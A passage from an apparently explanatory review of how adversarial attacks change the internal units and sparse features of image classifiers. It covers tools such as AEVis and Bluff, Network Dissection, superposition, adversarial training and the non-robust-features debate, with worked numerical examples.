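$$F_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{F_s\subseteq F}\big(p(x)-p(x;F_s)\big)^2+\lambda\lvert F_s\rvert$$

F is the set of all units, p(x) is the prediction for image x, and p(x; F_s) is the prediction when only the units in F_s contribute. The second term penalises large sets. Since there are too many sets to try them all, both versions give each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and optimise the weights. Liu and colleagues save time by estimating the effect of removing a unit as its activation times the gradient of the prediction. The estimated effect is 0 for a ball unit with an activation of 9 and a gradient of 0, and 0.5 for an ear unit with an activation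 of 5 and a gradient of 0.1.

The attack reduced the ResNet's accuracy on 1,000 images from 96.3% to 0.9%. An expert from a team that had won an adversarial attack competition used AEVis to study one of these images, a panda's head that the network misclassified as a guenon monkey. A unit for black patches resembling a panda's ear fired on the clean image but not on the attacked one, and a later unit for panda faces in turn failed to fire. A unit for monkey faces fired at the top right corner, where the expert noticed a dark strip between two bright ones, much like a guenon's face.

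Two years later, the same expert examined the same image with the new version and noticed that the strip was also in the clean photograph, where the monkey-face unit had not fired, so the strip alone could not explain the mistake. Cao and colleagues report that the expert then traced the response back to an earlier unit for animals' eyes, which had fired on a small spot in that corner that the attack seemed to have created. The expert also traced the missed ear to a unit for boundaries between black and white. The second account is better because it identifies a difference between the two images, although the first had seemed complete and its pictures had supported it.

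The explanation also depends on the network. When another expert gave the adversarial panda image to a VGG-16, the network classified it as a beagle with a probability of 46%. AEVis identified a unit that responds to a beagle's black nose and had fired on the panda's black ear.

AEVis is closer to a causal test than ranking units by how much they change, because it looks for units that are enough to preserve the prediction. But the expert inferred the chain from boundary to ear to label, and neither version tests it by restoring the boundary unit's clean activation to see whether the ear unit recovers.

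A datapath isn't unique either. Cao and colleagues trained a small network and found two equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer, each containing a different unit for deer heads. Two datapaths can therefore differ merely because the search picked different duplicates. To reduce this problem, they penalise choosing different units for the images being compared. This makes any remaining difference more credible, but it could also make the network's processing of two images seem more similar than it is.

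The AEVis researchers tested the method by counting how often an attacked image moved away from its own class and steadily towards the wrong one over the last eight layers measured. They compared each attacked image with the most similar image of the wrong class, across 100 classes, and found this pattern in about 4% of cases, against 1% with an earlier method. Cantareira and colleagues saw a sudden divergence in every experiment. The two criteria differ, and the AEVis one is strict, but the 4% figure is a reason not to assume that most attacks follow as clear a pattern as the panda's.

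### Summit and Bluff: hundreds of images at once

An explanation based on a single image may not hold for the attack in general. Bluff therefore combines hundreds of images, using a method adapted from Summit, a tool for studying what InceptionV1 has learned about a whole class.

In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) took each channel's maximum activation for every ImageNet image and counted how often the channel was among the strongest for images of each class. They did the same for connections, measuring how much of a channel's input came from each channel in the previous layer. From these counts they built a graph for each class, with feature visualisations as its nodes. The graph for the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, included a unit that responds to hands holding a fish.

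In *Bluff*, Das, Park and colleagues (2020) made such graphs for attacked images, using more than 900 adversarial images for a single class. They calculated the median of each unit's maximum activation separately for clean images of the original class, clean images of the target class and successfully attacked images. A unit's excitation is its median for the attacked images minus its median for the clean ones. When PGD made the network classify pandas as armadillos, it excited a unit that responds to small brown birds, along with units for scales, bumps and mesh. Das and colleagues suggest that armadillos share a round brown body with birds but not with pandas.

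Other cases fit less well. When diamondback snakes became vine snakes, the attack excited units for blue things such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. Weaker attacks relied on more units that were important to neither class:

| Attack | Such units, weaker attack | Such units, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |

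For the snakes, these units responded to spider legs, blue birds and car bonnets, among other things. Das and colleagues conclude that a weak attack adds up many small, unrelated effects. If so, an explanation based on one or two visible patterns, like the one for the zero, may fit strong attacks better than weak ones. The ε in Bluff limits the length of the whole change, so its values of 0.1 and 0.5 are not directly comparable with the 0.3 used for the zero and the panda.

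The two columns of counts may describe different kinds of photograph, because Bluff includes only successful attacks and a weak attack succeeds mainly on images that are easy to attack. "Important to neither class" means only that a unit is outside the ten strongest in its layer for each class. A path assembled from medians may not occur in any single image. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete units and watch the prediction change, but had not built this into Bluff.

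### Superposition and sparse features

Recent work on attacks looks at features spread over several units. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of an 18-layer ResNet and counted the active features for clean and attacked images. Images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD) activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean ones through most of the network, and 2.8 times as many in the last group of layers. The single-step fast gradient sign method left the count in that last group almost unchanged.

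The proposed reason is interference between features that overlap. If a layer stores features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where h is the layer's list of activations. With directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 5 on the second feature makes the first one read 3 even if its pattern is absent. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so such errors stay small, but an attacker can choose combinations that add up. This might explain units 5, 6 and 7 in the digit network. They may have changed because they overlap with a direction that the attack was pushing, in which case a visualisation of each unit by itself would show nothing relevant.

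Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. PGD found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, attacks also followed the overlaps, but less closely when the layer was wider. Accuracy under attack was still only 13.8% with the widest layer, compared with 11.5% with the narrowest, so overlap in that layer can't be the whole explanation. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient cause of vulnerability, not a necessary one.

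In what they call a preliminary experiment, they compared sparse features for 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images in a CLIP vision transformer. The attack could change pixel values by at most about five grey levels. They first checked that the autoencoder did not remove the attack. When they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, accuracy on the attacked images rose from 0% to 1% or 2% in three of the four layers tested, and to 11% in the last. They also included copies with random noise, a control missing from the zero and panda examples. But they compared only the number, overlap and strength of the active features, and did not trace any individual mistake to recognisable patterns.

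Sparse features may not make such tracing simple. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found features in an aircraft classifier that matched recognisable parts of aircraft. Removing the image regions where these features fired often affected the prediction, but suppressing single features inside the network had small effects and never changed the final label. A swapping test on the panda would therefore probably have to restore several features together to change the label from "kelpie".

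## Units that fire without their pattern: 500,000 adversarial images

Cantareira and colleagues followed one attacked image at a time, so their two cases cannot show how a unit usually behaves under attack. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) instead compared the clean photographs that most activated each unit with the adversarial images that most activated it. They wanted to know where in the network the mistake arises. The units might still respond to the objects in an attacked image, but not distinctly enough for a correct classification, or they might no longer respond to those objects.

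### Ten attacks on every photograph

Dong and colleagues made ten adversarial copies of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The target labels for a photograph were the ten that the networks considered least likely. To make a copy x* of a photograph x with target label y*, they searched for

$$\arg\min_{x^*}\ \lambda\,d(x,x^*)+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\ell\big(y^*,f^{(i)}(x^*)\big)$$

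Here d is the distance between the photograph and its copy, λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes, and ℓ is network i's loss for the target label. The sum covers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so a successful copy fools all three and is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one network. VGG-16's accuracy was 68.2% on the clean photographs and 0.3% on the copies, and the other two networks did equally badly on the copies.

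For each unit, Dong and colleagues kept the top 1% of each collection (500 clean photographs and 5,000 adversarial images) and marked the patches in each image that mattered most to the activation.

Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responds to bird heads in clean photographs. The adversarial images that activate it most strongly show various other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Adversarial photographs of real birds did not activate it in the same way. Other units in the three networks behaved similarly. Dong and colleagues conclude that such units respond only to recurring patches that help distinguish the output classes, and do not truly detect objects or their parts.

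### One score for content, one for prediction

To check this beyond a few examples, they described each unit's top images by the share belonging to each class. Let p be the shares for the clean photographs. The adversarial images have two sets of shares: q, which goes by what the images really show, and q̃, which goes by the labels the attack produced. Suppose a unit has these shares, with broad groups in place of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

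| Top images of the unit | Bird | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, by content (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adversarial, by content (q) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial, by prediction (q̃) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two scores are cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical shares and 0 for shares with no class in common. If the three groups count as unrelated, they are

$$\mathrm{CS}_1=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}=\frac{0.08}{0.825\times 0.906}\approx 0.11,\qquad \mathrm{CS}_2=\frac{p\cdot\tilde q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert\tilde q\rVert}=\frac{0.72}{0.825\times 0.906}\approx 0.96$$

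The unit's adversarial images have almost nothing in common with its clean ones except the label that the network gives them.

The full scores also give credit for related classes. Dong and colleagues measure how closely two classes are related by the number of steps, d, between them on the tree of WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The relatedness is exp(−d²/2), which is 0.14 for two kinds of cat two steps apart, but only 0.0003 for a Persian cat and a wolfhound, four steps apart. The full scores replace each product such as p·q with pᵀCq, where the matrix C holds these values for every pair of classes. The values fall so quickly with distance that two birds on distant branches would count as almost unrelated.

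A polysemantic unit can score high on both measures, although Dong and colleagues state that this is impossible because the attack changes the labels so much. Suppose a unit responds equally to birds and trucks, and its top adversarial images are half birds misread as trucks and half trucks misread as birds. All three sets of shares are the same, so both scores are 1, even though the network misclassified every image. A high content score for such a unit would not show that it still responds to what is in the picture.

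They also measured how specific each unit's pattern is. Colours and textures occur in many classes, while objects and parts occur in few, so they used pᵀCp, which is larger when the top clean images are concentrated in a few related classes. The validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so no class can fill more than a tenth of a unit's top 500. If none of those classes were related, the score could not exceed 0.1. A bird unit scored 0.17 and a unit for yellow things 0.05. Five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of units and chose the unit in each pair with the more consistent, higher-level pattern. Their choices agreed with the score in 84% to 89% of cases.

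In all three networks, the content score fell and the prediction score rose as units became more specific. So the units with the clearest meanings on clean photographs had the least reliable meanings under attack. However, this comparison pooled units from all the convolutional layers. Units for objects are mostly in late layers, so the trend might reflect a unit's closeness to the output as much as the kind of pattern it responds to. Comparing units within one layer would separate these two explanations.

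### The last convolutional layer as a whole

Dong and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved the activations of the whole last convolutional layer. Let φ(x*) be the layer's activations for an attacked image, and let Y and Y* be the activations for clean photographs of the original and target classes. With d̄ for the average distance, they calculated

$$r_1=\frac{\bar d(\phi(x^*),Y)}{\bar d(Y,Y)},\qquad r_2=\frac{\bar d(\phi(x^*),Y^*)}{\bar d(Y,Y^*)}$$

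Both ratios would average 1 if the attack had no effect on the layer. The average r₁ was 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18. The average r₂ was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76 for the same networks in that order. The attacked images had moved away from their own class and towards the target.

These ratios have different denominators, so they do not show which class an attacked image ended up closer to. If photographs of one class are typically 10 apart and the two classes are 14 apart, VGG-16's ratios put the attacked image 12.6 from its own class and 10.2 from the target, so it is closer to the target. If the classes are 20 apart, the distance to the target is 14.6, and the image is closer to its own class.

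The attacked images also produced activations that were unusual for the class the network predicted. Dong and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the activations from each class's training photographs, then measured how well an image fitted the distribution for its predicted class. Given one clean and one attacked image, the attacked one would score as the worse fit 82% of the time for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18. An attacked image of a truck can therefore strongly activate a bird-head unit while the layer's overall response is untypical of birds.

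### What the attack had to change

Unit 147's behaviour is less surprising given how the attack worked. An attacked image, like a visualisation of a class unit, has to activate late units that support its label.

Suppose the score for "bird" is twice the activation of a bird-head unit plus the activation of a feather unit. An attack that has to make a network label a truck as a bird raises this score most by exciting the bird-head unit. Among half a million images with many different targets, the ones that excite this unit most will then mostly have "bird" as their target, so a high prediction score is likely from the start. A low content score is also likely, because the attacks on bird photographs had to reduce the evidence for "bird", and every target was a label that the networks considered very unlikely.

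The outcome was still not certain in advance, because the attack had to change some late units but not necessarily the ones with recognisable meanings, and the mistake could have arisen in the three layers after VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The results count against the idea that the units still register the right objects and only the later layers go wrong. They do not show how the units would behave if the attack could succeed without changing them. One could test this by searching for an image that the network labels "bird" while a penalty keeps the bird-head unit's activation at its original level.

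### Network Dissection: units as fallible detectors

On clean photographs there is good evidence that some units do detect objects. Bau and colleagues, whose ablation experiment identified the units a network needs to recognise ski resorts, named those units with a method called Network Dissection. It marks the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 1% over all images, and a second network marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The score for unit u and concept c is the intersection over union:

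$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\text{share of positions with both the strong activation and the concept}}{\text{share of positions with at least one of them}}$$

Each unit is named after its best-scoring concept if the score is at least 4%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because a unit's marked area is only 1% of all positions. If a concept covers 4% of positions, even a unit that fires only on that concept cannot score above 1/4.

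Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of Bau and colleagues' VGG-16 scored 9% for aeroplanes. The network had learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, without any labels for aeroplanes. The team then used this unit alone to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes. A cutoff on the unit's activation gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracies on aeroplanes and on everything else.

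They also attacked a photograph of a ski resort until the network labelled it a bedroom, and examined the four most important units for each label. Activations fell for the snow, mountain, house and tree units. Activations rose for units that detect beds, people's heads and sofas, at places where the photograph had none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images with various targets, the units that changed most were those important to the original or target class.

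A bed unit that fires without a bed is much like a bird-head unit that fires without a bird. Bau and colleagues describe the attack as fooling a detector, while Dong and colleagues conclude that the unit was not really a detector. They disagree partly about how reliable a detector has to be, and on which images.

A shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), uses the milder word "ambiguous" for units that fire for unrelated concepts. It defines a unit's consistency with a concept as the probability that an image contains the concept, given that it activates the unit. This probability depends on which images are included. If a unit fires on 100 clean photographs and 95 of them contain birds, its consistency with birds is 0.95. Including 100 attacked images of trucks that also activate the unit lowers the consistency to 0.475, although the unit has not changed. The higher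 figure is useful for explaining ordinary photographs, but the lower one shows that the same explanation may mislead when someone could have altered the image.

When an adversarial image of a truck activates the bird-head unit, the visualisation of a bird head can still help to explain why the network classified it as a bird, but the visualisation does not describe anything in the truck image.

### Monkey neurons fail the same test

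Biological neurons would not count as object detectors either if a detector had to withstand every small change to an image. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons often prefer particular kinds of object. They could not read a brain's weights, so they trained a network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites, made adversarial images against that network, and showed them to the monkey. Over six days, they used each day's recordings to improve the network.

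For each of 17 sites, Guo and colleagues altered images from a category that normally drew a weak response. Changes with an average length of 4.0 were enough to raise the response to the level for the preferred category. At a length of 10, the average firing rate was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean images of the preferred category. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 10 is a typical change of about 7 grey levels out of 255. The altered images usually did not look like the preferred category. Guo and colleagues conclude that "object detector" is an insufficient description of such neurons.

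The units of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, relative to how much each unit's or site's response normally varied between clean images. However, the figures for the monkey are lower bounds, because the attacks came from an imperfect model of the neurons.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, point out that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust visual system. They assume that the altered images did not fool the monkey. If so, this part of the brain either does not represent an object's category or represents it across many neurons. They favour the second explanation, under which the monkey could still have recognised a dog when one site responded as if to something else. In the attacked networks, by contrast, the label changed and the activity of the last convolutional layer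 as a whole moved towards the wrong class.

### Promotion and suppression

In the ski-resort attack, evidence for the true label fell while evidence for the wrong one rose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance between the two. They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the alteration from one square at a time. Let d₀ be the resulting rise in the true label's score and dₜ the fall in the target's score. The promotion–suppression ratio is

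$$r=\log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

If restoring a square raises the true label's score by 0.5 and lowers the target's by 2, r is 2, so the alteration there mainly promoted the target. Values above 1 count as promotion of the target, values below −1 as suppression of the true label, and values in between as balanced. When an attack changed the label from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing squares were on the dog's face.

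Suppression alone seems an inefficient way to reach a chosen label. In one example, the target label for a photograph of a flatworm was "knot". When Xu and colleagues let the attack change only the areas that mattered most for "flatworm", the largest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

Xu and colleagues then applied Network Dissection to a 152-layer ResNet. The units whose strongly active areas changed most under PGD tended to be those that matched human concepts, especially in deep layers. They report that this link became more statistically significant as they went from comparing the 10 most affected units to comparing the 100 most affected. This doesn't necessarily mean the link was stronger, because an effect of the same size is easier to detect in a larger group.

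In two worked examples, the changes in the last layer matched the change in label. An attack that changed the label from "table lamp" to "studio couch" suppressed a lamp unit and promoted a sofa unit. Another, from "airliner" to "seashore", suppressed an aeroplane unit and promoted a beach unit. In the second example, an early unit for blue responded to both versions of the image, as expected, since sky and sea are both blue.

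Xu and colleagues also switched off ten of the most affected interpretable units. Accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. Switching off ten random units gave no benefit. The network was still easy to fool with 100 attack steps, when accuracy was 33.6% with the ten units off, compared with 15.7% with all units on.

### Successful and failed attacks

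All these comparisons leave out attacks that failed. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, included them, using five adversarially trained networks and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of their ways of ranking units was to switch each one off and measure the average fall in a class's score. They then calculated how PGD changed the average activation of each group:

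| Units important to | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| The class predicted after the attack | +32.6% | – |
| The other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| No class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

The activations of units for the true class fell further in failed attacks than in successful ones, so weakening them is not enough to change the label. In successful attacks, the units for one wrong class also became much more active. However, the two columns cover different photographs, and the failures may come mostly from photographs with so much evidence for the true class that the label stayed the same even after a large drop in activation.

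Kulkarni and Weng describe failed attacks as lowering the activations of all units, but this is true only of the averages across networks. In two of the five networks, the activations of units for other classes rose, by 5.1% and 13.4%. Averaging over the other classes could also hide a rise in one of them. If the units for one wrong class rose by 30% and those for the other eight fell by 9%, the average change would be −4.7%, close to the figure in the table. Reporting the wrong class with the largest rise in each failed attack would allow a fairer comparison with the successful ones.

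The objection to Dong and colleagues' experiment also applies here. Kulkarni and Weng selected units by their effect on a class's score, so the activations of these units are almost bound to change somewhat when the label changes.

Their defence gives separate evidence that the ranking matters. The network first classifies a slightly noisy copy of the image, then classifies the image again using mainly the 50 units most important to the first answer. For one network, accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose from 56.2% to 59.6%. When they added attacks that target the defence's reliance on the first answer, the improvement shrank to 1.8 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points, and keeping 50 random units instead gave no real improvement. The important units evidently carry some of the attack's effect, but relying mainly on them recovers little of the lost accuracy.

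### Changes outside the important units

An attack can change important units the most and still change many others. The scene network's last convolutional layer has 512 units. If the eight most important ones for two classes each changed by 10 and the remaining 504 each changed by 1, the important units would account for only 80 of the total change of 584. The average of −0.2% for units important to no class does not rule this out, because rises and falls cancel. Bau and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the sizes of the changes.

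Studies using sparse autoencoders suggest that such scattered changes are common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* counted more active features in attacked images than in clean ones. *Line of Sight* (2025) attacked a model that answers questions about images and found that the attack usually changed hundreds of features. The features that changed most appeared random and did not correspond to the change in the answer.

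This differs from the orderly exchange of snow for beds, but the two studies also used different methods. Bau and colleagues first chose units that matter to the two labels, while *Line of Sight* examined the features that changed most. Stevinson and colleagues argue that overlap between features allows one alteration to raise the target class and suppress the original one at the same time, so overlap could produce both results. An explanation that shows only the snow and bed units may be correct about those units but omit most of what the attack changed.

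### Training with a consistency term

Dong and colleagues tried to make units keep their patterns under attack. They continued training the three networks on clean and adversarial images with the loss

$$L=\alpha\,\ell\big(y,f(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(y,f(x^*)\big)+\beta\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert^2$$

The first two terms penalise wrong labels for the clean image x and its adversarial copy x*. The third, the consistency term, penalises any difference between the activations the two images produce in the last convolutional layer. Without it, a network could learn to label both images correctly while still processing them very differently. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.1, and used ten gradient steps to make each copy.

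After this training, a unit's top clean and adversarial images showed similar things. The content score stayed high and the prediction score stayed low, even for the most specific units. The average r₁ fell to between 0.98 and 0.99, and the average r₂ rose to between 0.87 and 0.92, so some movement towards the target class remained.

But these tests reused the 500,000 images made to fool the original networks. The retrained networks classified over 40% of them correctly, so it is not surprising that their units responded more to the real content. New single-step attacks on the retrained networks were much more damaging, as the last column shows. Each entry gives top-1 accuracy before and after retraining:

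| Network | Clean photographs | The 500,000 images | New attack, 5 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.5% → 49.9% | 0.3% → 41.4% | 0.4% → 3.8% |
| VGG-16 | 68.2% → 62.8% | 0.3% → 45.7% | 2.0% → 10.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.4% → 64.2% | 0.02% → 46.4% | 0.6% → 3.6% |

Dong and colleagues also used the retrained VGG-16 to find which units most influenced a decision. They removed one unit at a time and looked for the largest changes in the predicted probabilities. In one example, the network labelled an attacked photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as "moving van", but one of the most influential units responded to birds. A person who sees a bird pattern given as a reason for "moving van" has grounds to suspect an attack. Dong and colleagues give only a few such examples and did not measure how often people would spot an attack this way.

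The 2019 paper provides a harder test, because Dong and colleagues made new adversarial images for each network, including the retrained ones. They used Network Dissection to count how many units in the last convolutional layer matched an object or a texture:

| Network | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Textures, clean | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
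| AlexNet, retrained | 16.4% | 11.3% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16, retrained | 30.9% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, retrained | 33.8% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

Retraining clearly helped VGG-16's object units, though almost half of them still lost their match under attack. It helped the object units of ResNet-18 and AlexNet very little, and most of ResNet-18's improvement was in textures. The claim that retrained units respond to true objects therefore holds much better for VGG-16 than for the other two networks.

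Accuracy on clean photographs also fell more in the 2019 version. The drop was 5.6 percentage points for VGG-16, 10.7 for AlexNet and 12.3 for ResNet-18. Neither paper compares these networks with ones trained on the same adversarial images without the consistency term, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from that term and how much from adversarial training alone.

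## Robust networks: why their units look clearer

Dong and colleagues added a consistency term to adversarial training so that units would keep responding to the same patterns under attack. Even without this term, adversarial training changes what a unit's visualisation looks like. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that plain gradient ascent produces recognisable patterns in a robust ResNet-50, without blurring, jitter or a learned generator.

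There are two main explanations. The first is that standard networks rely partly on predictive patterns that people cannot see, and robust training removes them. The second is that standard networks store many overlapping features, and robust training reduces the overlap. The explanation we accept affects how we interpret a unit that fires on an adversarial image.

### Gradient ascent without constraints

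Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In each training step, PGD first changes the images to raise the loss, keeping the length of each change within a limit, ε. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. A pattern that PGD can erase or fake within this limit is of little use to a network trained this way.

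Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50s both ways, on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They studied the layer just before the class scores. If R(x) is that layer's list of activations, they visualised unit i by starting from an image x₀ and solving

$$\max_{\delta}\ R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

The search started from either noise or a photograph. In the standard network, it easily raised a unit's activation, but the result usually looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. In the robust network, different starting images led to the same recognisable pattern for a given unit. For two randomly chosen units, the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly.

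Constraints improve the standard network's pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues still found them much less recognisable than the robust network's unconstrained ones. They judged the pictures by eye, but the prediction experiments described earlier support their finding. People given synthetic images predicted how units would respond much better for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one.

The same search can add a feature to a photograph. Engstrom and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the chosen unit's activation exceeded that of every other unit in the layer, which left the original content recognisable. In the robust network, making a unit fire strongly added something visible, such as stripes for one unit and red limbs for another.

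They also measured this for the whole layer by changing one photograph, x₁, until its activations matched those of another, x₂. For the standard network, the result still looked like x₁, although its activations were nearly the same as those of x₂, while for the robust network it looked like x₂. When they limited how far x₁ could change, the standard network's activations still came close to the target, but the robust network's did not until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. The effect therefore extends well beyond the small changes the network was trained to resist.

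Adversarial training produces a different network from standard training, usually with slightly lower accuracy on clean images, and its units may respond to different things. A clear picture from a robust network therefore does not show what the corresponding unit in a standard network responds to.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Largely the same group proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over these patterns. An attacker can reverse the patterns with a small change to the image.

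They define a feature broadly, as any function f that gives a number for each image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

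A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose images contain a strong pattern A and a faint pattern B, and an attacker can change an image by a length of 0.15:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength in the two classes | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agreement with the label | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Agreement after the attack | 0.60 | −0.35 |

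The two patterns are equally good evidence on clean images. Under attack, A remains useful, while B points to the wrong class.

This also suggests why gradients look clearer in robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose images follow normal distributions. The best ordinary classifier weights each pattern by its average strength divided by its variance, which is 1 for A and 10 for B. Its gradient therefore consists mostly of B, although the visible difference between the classes is mostly A. They prove that robust training replaces each variance s with a larger value,

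$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+c+\sqrt{cs+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where c is 0 without an attack and grows with the attack's strength. If c is 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the difference between the class averages rises from 0.20 to 0.82. Gradient ascent then adds much more of what visibly separates the classes. The proof covers only this simple classifier, so for a deep network it is an analogy.

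### Training on mislabelled attacks

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels all looked wrong. They gave each image a new label t and used a standard network to make a small adversarial change, so that the network classified the image as t. They then trained a new network on the changed images and new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

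In one version, they chose t at random. In the other, t depended on the original class, so that every dog might become a "cat". Accuracy on the ordinary test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new label set by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

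The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes should call an ordinary dog a cat. The new network nevertheless classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The adversarial changes must have contained information about the target classes that also occurs in ordinary photographs. Random labels give weaker evidence because an attack may add a trace of a visible pattern, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work showing that a network can gain a little accuracy from such traces.

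They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed it until its activations in the last layer of a robust network matched those of the training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

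If this explanation is right, the constraints used in feature visualisation remove part of what a unit responds to. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. That conclusion may be too strong, because an explanation could include the visible patterns and a measure of how much of the response they leave unexplained. But it raises a serious problem for presenting a single natural-looking picture as a unit's preferred pattern.

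Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that non-robust features are useful in general. They made robust and non-robust versions of two datasets and trained several kinds of model on them, including some that learn without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a classifier trained with labels on the non-robust version reached 65% of its accuracy with ordinary images. A diffusion model's features reached 14%. With the robust version, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one type of training. They also found that networks trained on the robust version had little robustness against a stronger set of attacks.

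The second finding weakens the claim that removing features from the data is enough to make a network robust. The first matters less for explaining a classifier's units. Even if a shortcut helps only classifiers trained on labels, those classifiers still use it, so a visualisation that omits it is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial images that do not fool other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify well.

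### Many small overlaps

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, offers the other explanation, that attacks exploit the interference between overlapping features. In ordinary images this interference causes small errors, which a network can suppress by adding a negative constant to each sum. The constant is not enough when an attacker makes many errors add up.

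Suppose a wheel feature overlaps each of 50 other features by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 changes the wheel reading by only 0.005, but raising all 50 changes it by

$$50\times 0.05\times 0.1=0.25$$

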